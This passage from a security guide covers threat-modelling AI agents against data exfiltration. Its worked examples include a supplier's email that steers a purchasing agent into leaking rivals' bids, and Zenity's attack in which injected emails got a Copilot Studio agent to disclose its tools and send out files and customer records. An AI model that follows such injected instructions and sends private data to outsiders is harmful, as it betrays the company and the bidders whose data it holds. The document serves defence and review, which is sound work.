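An engineer might object that people often approve complicated systems part by part. The first premise is that a reviewer judges a connector by what it does alone, but a connector could also come with a stated guarantee about data flow, and some guarantees still hold when components are combined. By McCullough's theorem, for example, if every component is restrictive, or is an untrusted program that can only send up and receive down, then the whole system is restrictive and nobody needs to examine the combination.

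*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, whether that data may leave the organisation, and whether the tool sends anything outside. Before the agent starts, software merges the policies of all its tools by taking the strictest value of each item, and rejects the set of tools if the policies conflict. For example, it rejects the combination of a tool that reads confidential files and a tool that makes web requests, even though each passes its own checks.

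Adding a tool can only make the merged policy stricter, so Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer needs to assess only the new tool, without auditing the whole chain again. This part-by-part review depends on software to combine the parts correctly and compare the whole set at once. For example, if one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, every pair shares a zone but no zone is allowed for all three.

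The researchers tried every combination of 16 policies, covering 32 tools. Their default mode lets tools work together only if they handle data at the same level of sensitivity. A looser mode lets tools at different levels work together but blocks data rated above "public" from reaching tools that send data outside.

| | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default mode | 79.2% | 95.5% |
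| Looser mode | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These rates depend on how the researchers spread their policies across the four sensitivity levels, as they acknowledge, so another company's rates would differ. The rates also count rejected combinations and don't measure how many attacks the system stops. But they show how restrictive the guarantee can be. In the default mode, the policy for sending email conflicted with every other policy in the catalogue, so the purchasing agent, which needs both file search and email, could never have started.

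Part-by-part approval can therefore be sound if each guarantee covers where data may go, still holds after the parts are connected, and doesn't rely on the model to enforce it. For example, a useful guarantee is that a connector can send mail only to the organisation's own staff, with the mail server rejecting everything else. A guarantee that the connector encrypts its traffic doesn't meet this standard, because an encrypted message can still carry a rival's price to a supplier. Even a useful guarantee can be narrow in scope. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that access control on file search does nothing for secrets placed in the agent's instructions. It also says that defences against single weaknesses rarely compose, and lists compositional security as a subject for further research.

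The model is the one part that every path goes through, and it has no such guarantee. To satisfy noninterference for the bids, the purchasing agent would have to answer each supplier exactly the same way whether or not the bids were in its files. But a language model computes each word of a reply from all the text it has been given, so a bid the agent has read can affect any part of the answer. Training can make leaks rare, as the low attack rates for the best models suggest, but it can't establish noninterference, which has to hold for every email a supplier might send, including ones nobody has tested.

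It is safer to treat the model as Bell and LaPadula treated an untrusted program, and to rely on the software around it to prevent leaks. Microsoft describes systems that do this by labelling what the agent has read and blocking any action not allowed under those labels. If a vendor or builder says a connector is safe to combine with others, the reviewer should ask what stops the agent from sending confidential text through it. If the answer is the agent's instructions or the model's training, the reviewer still has to examine the whole agent.

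## Threat-modelling the whole agent, step by step

A threat model is a written record of what could go wrong in a system, how much harm it would do, and what someone has decided to do about it. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, the practice developed for software with known code paths and predictable inputs. An agent has neither, so the procedure below assumes that outside text can steer the model and works out what an outsider could gain from that, rather than trying to predict what the model will do.

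1. Record the agent's actual configuration, not the builder's description of it.
2. Draw the boundary wide enough to include shared stores and connected agents.
3. List the data sources, the entries for outside text and the exits.
4. Form every combination of one data source, one entry and one exit.
5. Strike out a combination only if something other than a model's good behaviour prevents it.
6. Rank the rest by the harm they would do and by how easily an outsider can reach the entry.
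7. Record a decision and an owner for each.

The purchasing agent's settings list has three data sources, three entries and three exits. A company that reviews each part separately makes nine decisions. Following the seven steps leads to 27 decisions, one for each combination of source, entry and exit.

| Step | Nine parts reviewed singly | The whole agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Configuration | "It answers suppliers from 300 files" | Builder's credentials, 12,000 files, a trigger that accepts mail from any sender |
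| 2. Boundary | The agent's settings page | Also the mailbox, file store, supplier table and chat window, and any other agent that uses them |
| 3. Lists | 3 data sources, 3 entries, 3 exits | The same nine parts |
| 4. Combinations | None formed | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| 5. Striking out | Nothing to strike out | None of the 27 goes |
| 6. Ranking | Nothing to rank | Worst: a supplier's email, rivals' bids, an email reply |
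| 7. Decisions | Nine approvals | 27 decisions in three groups, each with an owner |

### Recording the agent and drawing its boundary

In step 1, the reviewer copies each setting from the screen or system where it takes effect, and dates the copy so that the next reviewer can see what has changed. Builders' descriptions tend to leave out which values the model fills in for each tool, such as an email's recipient, and whose actions can start the agent. For example, the analyst would say that suppliers' emails start the agent, but any email triggers it.

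Step 2 is included because failures often occur where components join, as Microsoft says in its guidance on threat-modelling AI. In an example from Snyk that involves no attacker, one agent queries a customer database and another posts updates to Slack. An employee asks for a report on the top five customers to be shared on Slack. A coordinating program selects the posting agent to receive the result before the first agent has fetched anything, and customers' names, emails and balances end up in a public channel. Each agent would pass a review that covered only that agent.

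A similar problem appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026. In one hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

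A boundary that included every system connected to the agent, directly or indirectly, would take in the whole company. The reviewer can stop at a system after finding out who writes what the agent reads there and who reads what the agent writes there. For the purchasing agent, the analyst doesn't know whether another team's agent saves notes in any of the folders, so the reviewer has to ask the platform's administrator and should record "unknown" in the threat model until there is an answer.

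### Forming the combinations and striking some out

Step 4 is multiplication, which a spreadsheet can do. The only difficulty is that the purchasing agent's data sources also contain outside text, as an earlier section showed. If the reviewer also counts the files, the supplier table and old mail as entries, the same nine parts give 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 combinations instead of 27. The extra 27 have the same data and exits as the first 27, so a barrier around the data or at the exit covers both sets. A barrier at the inbox doesn't cover the extra 27, because their outside text is already in the data sources.

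A threat model most easily goes wrong at step 5, because builders can think of a plausible reason why almost any path won't work. A path can be ruled out only if it would still fail when the model did exactly what an attacker told it to do.

| Reason offered | Does it strike out the combination? |
| --- | --- |
| The instructions forbid it | No, because the model may not follow them |
| The model resists injections, or a filter scans the mail | No, because both depend on a model's judgement |
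| A colleague reads each reply first | No, but it lowers the rank; a colleague can miss a price in an ordinary sentence |
| The agent's account can't open that file | Yes, after a test search |
| The mail server rejects outside recipients | Yes, for the email exit only |
| The chat window loads no outside images and shows no links | Yes, after a test, until the vendor changes the window |

None of the "yes" reasons applies to the purchasing agent as built, so all 27 combinations stay. The agent's account can open the bids, its replies have to reach suppliers, its web tool can open a supplier's page, and nobody has tested the chat window.

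Six of them are still possible, though they look as if they could be ruled out. Three rely on an instruction in an email or its attachment making a chat window load an image. No colleague is chatting with the agent when the email arrives, but the agent can still find the message in a later chat. The other three combine a web page with an email reply. The reply goes to whoever wrote in, so someone who controls only the web page wouldn't receive it, but a supplier can easily have both a website and an email account.

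### Ranking what is left

For the purchasing agent, the reviewer could score harm and ease of access from 1 to 3 and multiply the two scores. The files get 3 for harm because they include rivals' bids. Old mail gets 2 because it may mention prices and disputes. The supplier table gets 1, assuming it holds only contact details and delivery notes. Emails and attachments get 3 for access because anyone who knows the address can send them. Web pages get 2 because the outsider must first get the agent to open the page.

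| | Emails (3) | Attachments (3) | Web pages (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files, including rivals' bids (3) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Old mail (2) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Supplier table (1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each cell stands for three combinations, one per exit, so six combinations score 9. Differences between the exits can break the tie. The email reply ranks first because it needs no colleague and can carry whole documents, while an image needs a colleague to use the chat, and a web address holds only about a page of text. The scores are only good for sorting, and a 6 doesn't mean two-thirds of the harm of a 9.

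Ease of access should count towards the score. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives the same kind of attack a higher severity score in a scenario where the attacker needs no privileges than in one where the attacker needs high privileges. A path that only an administrator could start may belong near the bottom of the list, even if the data is valuable.

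Different reviewers can reach similar rankings if they answer fixed questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for shopping agents by answering 21 set questions about each one. The researchers calculated severity from the answers instead of asking raters to choose it. The calculated severity fell in the same band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because one of the study's measures of agreement had a wide margin of error, from 0.52 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It still supports writing down what a "3" means before anyone starts scoring.

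### Decisions and owners

Salesforce's training course *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks* offers three options for each risk: fix it, monitor it or accept it. In the course's example, an agent with too much access to data is monitored, with an alert if it goes outside approved systems. Monitoring would be a poor choice for the purchasing agent because its file store is an approved system, so reading from it wouldn't trigger that alert. Even a good alert would probably arrive after the supplier had received the reply.

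The owner should be whoever would have to answer for the loss. The analyst gains from the agent and can't accept a risk on behalf of the bidders or the company. Sorting the 27 combinations by data source keeps the number of owners small:

| Data source | Combinations | Top score | Decision (invented) | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files, including rivals' bids | 9 | 9 | Fix before the agent runs again | Head of purchasing |
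| Old mail | 9 | 6 | Fix within 30 days | Head of purchasing |
| Supplier table | 9 | 3 | Accept for six months, then review | Manager of supplier records |

Each decision also needs a date and the evidence behind it. If someone later adds bank details to the supplier table, the manager can see that the acceptance was based on a table without them.

### The worst path from start to finish

The highest-ranked path consists of a supplier's email, rivals' bids and an email reply. This is the theft described in the first section, and the table adds the check the company relies on at each point.

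| What happens | What checks it | Why the check lets it through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier emails a routine question with an extra paragraph of instructions | The mail filter looks for malware and known scams | It is ordinary text from a real supplier |
| The trigger passes the email to the model | The trigger looks for new mail | Any new mail qualifies |
| The model searches the files for competing bids | The file store checks the account | The analyst may open the bids |
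| The model puts the prices in its answer | The analyst's instructions | Nothing enforces them |
| The reply goes to the supplier | The reply action allows only the sender as recipient | The sender is the thief |
| The log records a search and a reply | An auditor looks for forbidden actions | Both actions are allowed |

Most of the checks are ordinary software, and each works as its designers intended. Even so, the supplier can get the prices unless the model ignores the extra paragraph.

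### Zenity's copy of a published agent

In 2025, researchers at Zenity carried out an attack of this kind on an agent with even fewer parts. Microsoft had released a video in October 2024 of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft described it as a pilot for taking on new clients and said it showed that lead time could fall by 90% and administrative work by 30%. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* calls it a customer-service agent and describes a simplified replica, the same one that appears in Sharbat's article.

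| Setting | Zenity's replica |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Pass each customer's request to the right employee, with background on the customer |
| What starts it | Any email to the customer-service inbox |
| Data sources | A file matching accounts to employees, about 10 rows long; customer records in Salesforce |
| Exit | A tool that sends email |
| Human approval | None |

The researchers played an attacker who knew only the inbox's address. They emailed the agent to ask for the names of its knowledge sources and, in another email, for a list of its tools. The agent answered both, and its list included an internal Copilot Studio search tool that the researchers hadn't added. Now that they knew the names, they told the agent to email them the contents of the file, and it sent every row. They then told it to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send those too. According to Zenity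 Labs, dozens of records arrived, as many as would fit in one message, and no employee had clicked on anything.

The demonstration shows one email's worth of records from a test system, not the company's entire customer database, which Zenity describes taking. An attacker could presumably have got more by asking again. The demonstration also doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked data, since that agent may have had safeguards that weren't visible in a video.

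Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. After the fix, Zenity's attack emails stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* agrees with Zenity that the fix covers the attack as described and that attackers can find other wordings, even though its writer admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports. Tenable's travel-booking test, published in December 2025, doesn't show whether the email route had reopened, because the researchers typed their requests into the chat.

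A reviewer could have found the path with little work. The replica has two data sources, one entry and one exit, so step 4 gives two combinations. Both start with an incoming email and end with an outgoing one, and the data comes from either the account file or the customer records. Zenity's attack used both. Step 5 would have kept them on the list, because only the agent's instructions stood in the way. After April 2025 there was also a filter, but a filter isn't a sufficient reason to remove a path from the list.

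In Zenity's test, the agent told a stranger who asked what the files and tools were called. This also matters for step 6, where a reviewer might otherwise rank a path lower because an outsider wouldn't know those names.

### STRIDE

Security specialists already have methods for threat-modelling, and some of them look for harms that the seven steps leave out. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. Its name stands for six kinds of threat:

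- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering
- repudiation, or denying an action that nobody can prove
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one shouldn't have

According to the summary of the method in *ThreatForest* (2026), the analyst lists these threats using a *data-flow diagram*, which shows a system's parts and the data that moves between them.

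STRIDE would find problems with the purchasing agent that aren't among the 27 combinations. For example, someone could forge a supplier's address, flood the inbox to run up costs, or get the agent to tell a rival the wrong closing date. STRIDE is less reliable at catching the theft of the bids. A reviewer would write "information disclosure" at the file store, see that only permitted accounts can open the bids, and probably mark the threat as handled.

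A second version of STRIDE examines each interaction between two parts instead of each part alone. This comes closer to covering the theft, but the theft involves three parts. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared the two versions in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. Their participants were 45 master's students, most of them new to such methods, who analysed a home-monitoring system. They found no significant difference in the share of correct threats or in how quickly the students found them. The experiment couldn't establish that the versions were equivalent, and the system contained no AI agent.

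*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that analysts can't use STRIDE to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE instead of replacing it, adding agent-specific threats such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools.

### Attack trees

An *attack tree* starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into smaller goals. An AND branch needs all of its sub-goals, and an OR branch needs only one. For the purchasing agent, the goal "obtain private data" splits into three sub-goals joined by AND:

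- reach a data source: files OR supplier table OR old mail
- steer the model: email OR attachment OR web page
- get the data out: reply OR web request OR image or link

Step 4 amounts to an attack tree with a fixed shape, with nine end points and 27 ways for an attack to succeed. Drawing the tree shows that an attacker needs one item from each list. A specialist can also extend a branch, for example by splitting "email" into a new message, a forwarded message and a reply to an old conversation.

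The weakness is that someone has to think of the goal and the end points. A tree drawn by the analyst would have only one exit, the email reply, and would look just as complete, so step 3 has to come before drawing the tree.

### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, promotes a threat-modelling method for AI agents called MAESTRO. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model (layer 1) to the surrounding ecosystem of agents and services (layer 7), and traces how a threat in one layer can spread to others. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) built the method into a program that scans source code.

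Leath and Huang scanned an agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications outside. The scan mapped 24 assets and 169 data flows and reported nine threats. Four were of medium severity, and in each, data passed from one component to another unchecked. They write that teams often put off fixing such findings. Together, the four formed a complete path from a user's message to the database and out through a notification.

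That is the same lesson as the 27 combinations, and MAESTRO's upper layers also cover monitoring, compliance and other agents, which a reviewer might otherwise forget. But Leath and Huang don't report how many threats STRIDE alone found in the same code, so only their description supports their claim that it would have missed the full path. They also place tool use in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another, which suggests that two reviewers could file the same threat under different layers. Staff-built agents also usually have no source code for such a program to scan.

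### System-theoretic analysis

Safety engineers have long dealt with accidents in which no component failed. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), they model a system as a hierarchy of controllers and look for losses that arise from interactions among components that are each working "as designed" (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). They use it on aircraft and medical pumps. The method is rigorous but takes a lot of labour.

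Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a small agent that reads a calendar, moves events and emails the people affected. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to a colleague. The agent has no attacker to blame and all its tools work correctly. Their adapted method would go like this for the purchasing agent:

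1. List everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. Rival bidders belong here.
2. Write down what each of them values. Bidders value the secrecy of their prices.
3. Turn each value into a loss: a competitor learns a bidder's price.
4. Find the agent's actions that could cause it: the agent sends text from one supplier's bid to another supplier.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a rule for each: no message to a supplier may contain anything from another supplier's bid.

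STPA covers accidental leaks, which the 27 combinations miss because they all begin with outside text. For example, an honest supplier might ask what a competitive price would be, and the agent might answer using rivals' bids. STPA also ends with a rule that separate software could enforce. But it depends heavily on the first list, and a reviewer who forgets the rival bidders may never record the loss of their prices.

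In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies write that security risks in agents often emerge from interactions, and that traditional component-level analysis "is insufficient". They recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, for analysing planned or working systems, and a related method, CAST, for finding the causes of an incident.

The recommendation is weaker than it sounds because it comes in a chapter on future risks, addressed to security practitioners and researchers, and the passage gives no worked example or evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. In their earlier advice on deploying agents, the agencies tell organisations to base their threat models on published lists of AI risks, such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. They acknowledge in the later chapter that these lists focus on weaknesses in language models and may not fully capture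 attacks unique to agents. An organisation that reads only the deployment advice would miss this caveat.

### What trials have shown

No published trial appears to have compared STRIDE, attack trees, MAESTRO and STPA on the same agent, and nobody has tested the seven steps against them. The case for using the steps is that they check directly for the combination that leaks data, and would have revealed the path in Zenity's replica.

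Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closest to a trial in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied three methods designed for AI systems to one company's software, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The software runs on Microsoft's Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio. They checked the results against OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, one of which didn't apply.

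| Method | Risks covered, of nine | Prompt injection | Excessive agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-as-a-Service framework | 3 | Missed | Missed |
| ADMIn | 4 | Found | Missed |
| ThreatFinderAI | 4 | Found | Missed |

"Excessive agency" means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs, which fairly describes the purchasing agent. All three methods missed excessive agency, although their designers had AI in mind. The study covers one system, and the researchers mapped the findings to OWASP's list themselves, using a cautious rule that may have lowered the counts. It measures how much of the list each method covered, not how many working attacks each would have found.

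Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to the payment system, then had an automated version of STRIDE analyse the same system without access to the list. The STRIDE analysis fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 and found no threats outside the list. Coverage was good for attacks that fake someone's authority (8 of 9) and weaker for those that corrupt what the agent reads (6 of 10).

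This comparison favours MAESTRO because it used the MAESTRO list as the standard. A language model did the STRIDE analysis, with one run for each version of the system, and an experienced person might have found more or fewer threats. Even so, two-thirds coverage makes it hard to argue that STRIDE is useless for agents. A reviewer who already knows STRIDE can reasonably keep using it for other harms and add steps 4 and 5 for leaks. STPA takes more work, which is easier to justify for a few agents that could do serious damage than for every agent in a department.

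### What a builder can do alone

The analyst could do much of this work without security training. Steps 1, 3 and 4 need patience and a template. The purchasing agent uses the analyst's own account, so the analyst can run the test searches and see the bids come up. The analyst also knows better than a security specialist which documents a competitor would want, which helps with the harm scores in step 6.

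Other parts need help:

- In step 2, an administrator has to say which guests and other agents use the same folders, because the analyst can't see this.
- In step 3, somebody with access to a test server has to check whether the chat window loads outside images.
- In step 5, a specialist should review every combination that the builder struck out, since the builder wants the agent to go live and may not know which settings the software really enforces.
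- In step 7, the owner of the data has to make the decision.

A simple method can leave a non-specialist with false confidence. Salesforce has learners map a workflow, mark where the agent touches people, data or systems, ask what could go wrong at each point, and plan a response to the top three risks. This is a sensible introduction that catches missing approvals and failed hand-offs. But learners consider each point separately, so the analyst could complete the exercise for the purchasing agent without considering the bids and the reply together.

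Even professional developers may need prompting. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven members of the team whose software they had analysed, and one said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers asked for templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their usual task tracker. They had read a report on the three methods but hadn't tried them, so their answers are only predictions of what would help.

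### Signs of a poor threat model

Someone checking a finished threat model can often spot trouble without repeating the work:

- It lists parts and approvals but contains no path from data to an exit.
- It describes the agent's purpose where it should describe its access, such as "300 files" for an account that opens 12,000.
- The only exits are the tools that the builder added to send something.
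- The diagram stops at the agent, with no shared folder, guest or other agent on it.
- The reason for dismissing a path is the agent's instructions, the model's test scores or a filter.
- The threats would fit any agent. "Prompt injection could cause data leakage" names no file, sender or recipient.
- Almost everything is "medium", so nobody can tell what to fix first.
- The owner is "IT" or the builder, or a risk is "accepted" with no name or date.
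- Nothing records a test, even for claims that a ten-minute test could settle.
- The agent has changed since the date on the model. Leath and Huang call this drift "the real enemy", because a new tool or a reworded instruction can open a path that a careful first review had no reason to consider.

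## Closing a path by changing the configuration

An exfiltration path needs private data, outside text and an exit, so an administrator or builder can close it by removing any one of them. Most of the changes below need only a settings screen. But somebody added each part for a reason, and the agent does less without it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a short guide to what an agent should give up. It advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

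- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a record or a booking, so the last property covers damage as well as theft. A session ends when the model starts afresh with none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

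Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox. The theft fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, if it has no real private data, or if it can send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. The purchasing agent can't use the first remedy because its job is to read suppliers' mail, and it needs some company data to answer them. The remaining remedies are to restrict what it sends and reduce the company data it can read.

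An agent with only two of the rule's properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the diagram published with the rule as labelling every overlap of two properties "Safe". But an agent that reads outside text and sends email, with no access to private data, can still send phishing messages from the company's address. One that reads outside text and private data but can't send anything can still give an employee a false answer. Meta concedes much of this, listing agents' mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation among the limitations, and calls the rule a supplement to giving each agent as little access as possible.

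The rule also treats each property as either present or absent. An agent that can read 300 files counts the same as one that can read 12,000, so a reviewer who only counts properties would see no benefit in removing the bids.

### What each change stops and costs

| Change | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the data the agent can read | Theft of whatever was removed | Somebody has to sort the files | Theft of the rest |
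| Give the agent its own account | Access that grows when the builder changes job | An account to look after | Anything the new account can open |
| Remove web access | Instructions on web pages, and data in requested addresses | The agent can't check suppliers' sites | Email and chat |
| Restrict recipients | Mail to anyone not on the list | Little for an internal agent, a lot for one that serves outsiders | Theft by a permitted recipient |
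| Stop images and outside links in answers | Leaks through a colleague's browser | Possibly the chat itself | Every other exit |
| Let the agent draft but not send | Replies that go out without a person's action | A person's time for each message | Drafts that people send without reading |
| Split the agent in two | Outside text reaching the part that holds data | Questions that don't fit a fixed list | Wrong choices from the list |

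### Cutting the data

An agent loses value if it can't reach the data its task requires, but the purchasing agent has no use for 97.5% of the files it can open. In SC Media's *How the ‘Lethal Trifecta’ sets the conditions for stealing data on command*, Gabe Jackson of Oso, a company that sells authorisation software, argues that useful agents need sensitive data and that removing access "neuters their value". But he also recommends narrow permissions, such as access to a single record instead of a whole table.

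The most dependable way to close the path is to give the agent its own account with access to only the 300 files. Someone then has to set up the agent's connections again under the new account, including the one its trigger uses. The files should also have their own folder, because if the account can read a shared folder, the agent will be able to read any bid a colleague later saves there.

An administrator can instead leave the permissions alone and set a policy that stops the AI tool from using certain files. Such policies can fail, as in the February 2026 error, when Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails despite them. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory of 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up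 labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

The employees were allowed to open those emails, so the error didn't by itself send anything to an outsider. The same error would have been worse in an agent that answers suppliers, because the policy might have been the last control keeping confidential emails out of its replies. If the agent's account has no permission to open a file, the file store blocks the request even when the AI tool fails to apply its policy.

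A reviewer who has to rely on a policy should test it with a labelled message in every folder the agent can search. Testing only the inbox would have missed the February error.

### Removing the web and outside images

The builder can remove the purchasing agent's web tool but could put it back later. An administrator can prevent that with a data policy. According to Microsoft, a policy can block web requests and public websites used as knowledge sources, or allow only listed addresses. A list works well for an agent that needs one government site. The purchasing agent's list would have to include suppliers' sites, and a supplier could read any data the agent sent in a web request by checking its own server log.

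Companies that need to keep web access can filter it. Without such a filter, Copilot Studio agents have "unrestricted outbound access", in the words of Microsoft's security guidance. Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* describes a service that checks agents' traffic against lists of sites and blocks what the rules forbid. This could cover web requests that the company's own firewall never sees. But it is still a preview, which Microsoft says isn't meant for production use, and it has several gaps:

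- The rules apply to the whole company, so an administrator can't allow a site for one agent only.
- It doesn't cover Copilot Studio's Bing searches.
- It supports a limited list of connectors, which includes Outlook and Teams but not SharePoint.
- Existing custom connectors don't use it until somebody updates them.

Images and links in answers are harder to turn off, because Microsoft's table of what data policies can block in Copilot Studio doesn't list them. It does list the channels where a builder can publish an agent, such as Teams or SharePoint. If a test shows that one chat window loads outside images, the administrator can block that channel and leave a safer one open. At least one channel has to stay open, because Microsoft doesn't let builders publish an agent that has no permitted channel. If every window loads outside images, the analyst has to stop sharing the purchasing agent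 with the 80 colleagues, and shouldn't use its chat either.

### Restricting who receives email

If an agent serves only employees, the mail server can reject any message the agent addresses to someone outside the company. In Microsoft's low-code tools, the Outlook connector adds identifying lines to the header of each message it sends, and an administrator writes a mail-server rule that rejects messages with those lines if the recipient is external (Microsoft, 2021). The mail server enforces this rule regardless of what the model does, so injected text can't bypass it.

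Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* (2020) confirmed in a November 2026 update that the method still works for the Outlook connector. The method can miss custom connectors, web requests and outside email services. Both accounts describe messages from Power Automate and Power Apps, so the administrator should send a test message from the agent itself.

The purchasing agent has to write to outsiders. A "reply only to the sender" setting would stop it from sending bids to other addresses, but that fails here because the attacker is the sender. Limiting it to a list of registered suppliers would shut out strangers but has the same weakness, because the people who most want to see a rival's bid are registered suppliers.

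### Data policies

Most settings apply to one connector at a time. Power Platform, the family of Microsoft products that includes Copilot Studio, also has a rule about combinations. Microsoft's *Connector classification* explains that an administrator puts each connector in one of three groups: Business, Non-Business or Blocked. Nobody can use a Blocked connector or build an app or automated workflow that mixes Business and Non-Business ones. For example, if SharePoint is in Business and Gmail is in Non-Business, employees can build something that uses either one, but not both. The same restriction applies to Copilot Studio agents.

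This is the right kind of rule for the problem, because a builder can't avoid it by having each connector approved separately. But the group names encourage administrators to sort connectors by whether they are for work, while whether data can leak depends on what a connector can read and where it can send data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Connectors and Data Loss Prevention policies*, a model configuration for government agencies, puts SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams together in Business. This is reasonable because they are all work tools, but it puts the purchasing agent's file search and email in the same group, so the policy doesn't block the agent.

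An administrator could move Outlook to Non-Business to keep it apart from SharePoint, but this would also stop every harmless workflow covered by the policy that reads a SharePoint file and emails a colleague about it. An agent with only the Outlook connector could still leak data. The connector can read outside text in new mail, read private data in old mail, and send mail. Because this one connector has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, regrouping connectors cannot separate them.

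The obvious solution, switching off the connector's send action and leaving the rest, appears to be unavailable for the business Outlook connector. Microsoft's post on common misconfigurations tells administrators to restrict risky email actions with a feature called connector action control. But Microsoft's *Connector action control* says the feature works only for connectors that a policy can block, and Microsoft's list of connectors that can't be blocked includes Outlook. An older post, michev.info's *Power platform DLP gets advanced granular controls*, says the business Outlook connector lacks these controls, although the connector for personal Outlook.com accounts has them.

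Microsoft's newer system, *Advanced connector policies*, can do this. It blocks everything unless an administrator allows it, down to single actions. In what Microsoft calls a Managed Environment, an administrator could let builders read mail and save drafts through Outlook but not send. However, the new system drops the Business and Non-Business groups, which Microsoft says weren't "deemed effective in policy management", along with the rule against mixing them. Builders may therefore combine any connectors on the allowed list.

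A company can run the old and new policies together, in which case the stricter setting applies. It should be careful with the option to use only the new policies, because this would leave web requests without a connector policy. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, that option ignores all the older policies, and the new system doesn't yet cover web requests or custom connectors.

The new system may not be available to every company. Microsoft announced its general release in June 2026, but according to an update in the copy of the notice that itelio posted, the feature "has been disabled" and a new date will follow. The reviewer should check for it in the company's own admin centre.

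Microsoft has enforced data policies for every Copilot Studio customer since early 2025, but they have no effect until someone writes one. By default, according to Microsoft's guidance, every connector is available to every builder. A new policy can break agents that people rely on, because the platform suspends agents that violate it, usually within an hour and at most within 24, according to Microsoft's *Data policies*. An administrator can check which agents a policy will affect in the platform's inventory, which has listed each agent's connectors, in preview, since June 2026.

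Microsoft's documentation isn't always consistent about what a policy can do. According to one page, administrators can stop builders from adding event triggers by blocking the "Microsoft Copilot Studio" connector, but another page lists that connector among those that can't be blocked. An administrator who needs this rule should test it by trying to add a trigger once it is set.

Other vendors arrange their controls differently, so a reviewer can't assume they have a rule against mixing. On ServiceNow, the nearest measure described so far is AppOmni's advice to split agents into small teams. OpenAI's guidance for businesses says that permissions and policies must keep working when the agent is mistaken, a principle that applies on any platform. A mail-server rule meets this requirement, unlike an instruction in the agent's prompt.

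### Whether people read what they approve

When an agent has to keep all three properties, Meta falls back on a person's approval, and Microsoft recommends the same for high-risk steps. In the best current figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

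In an experiment run by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

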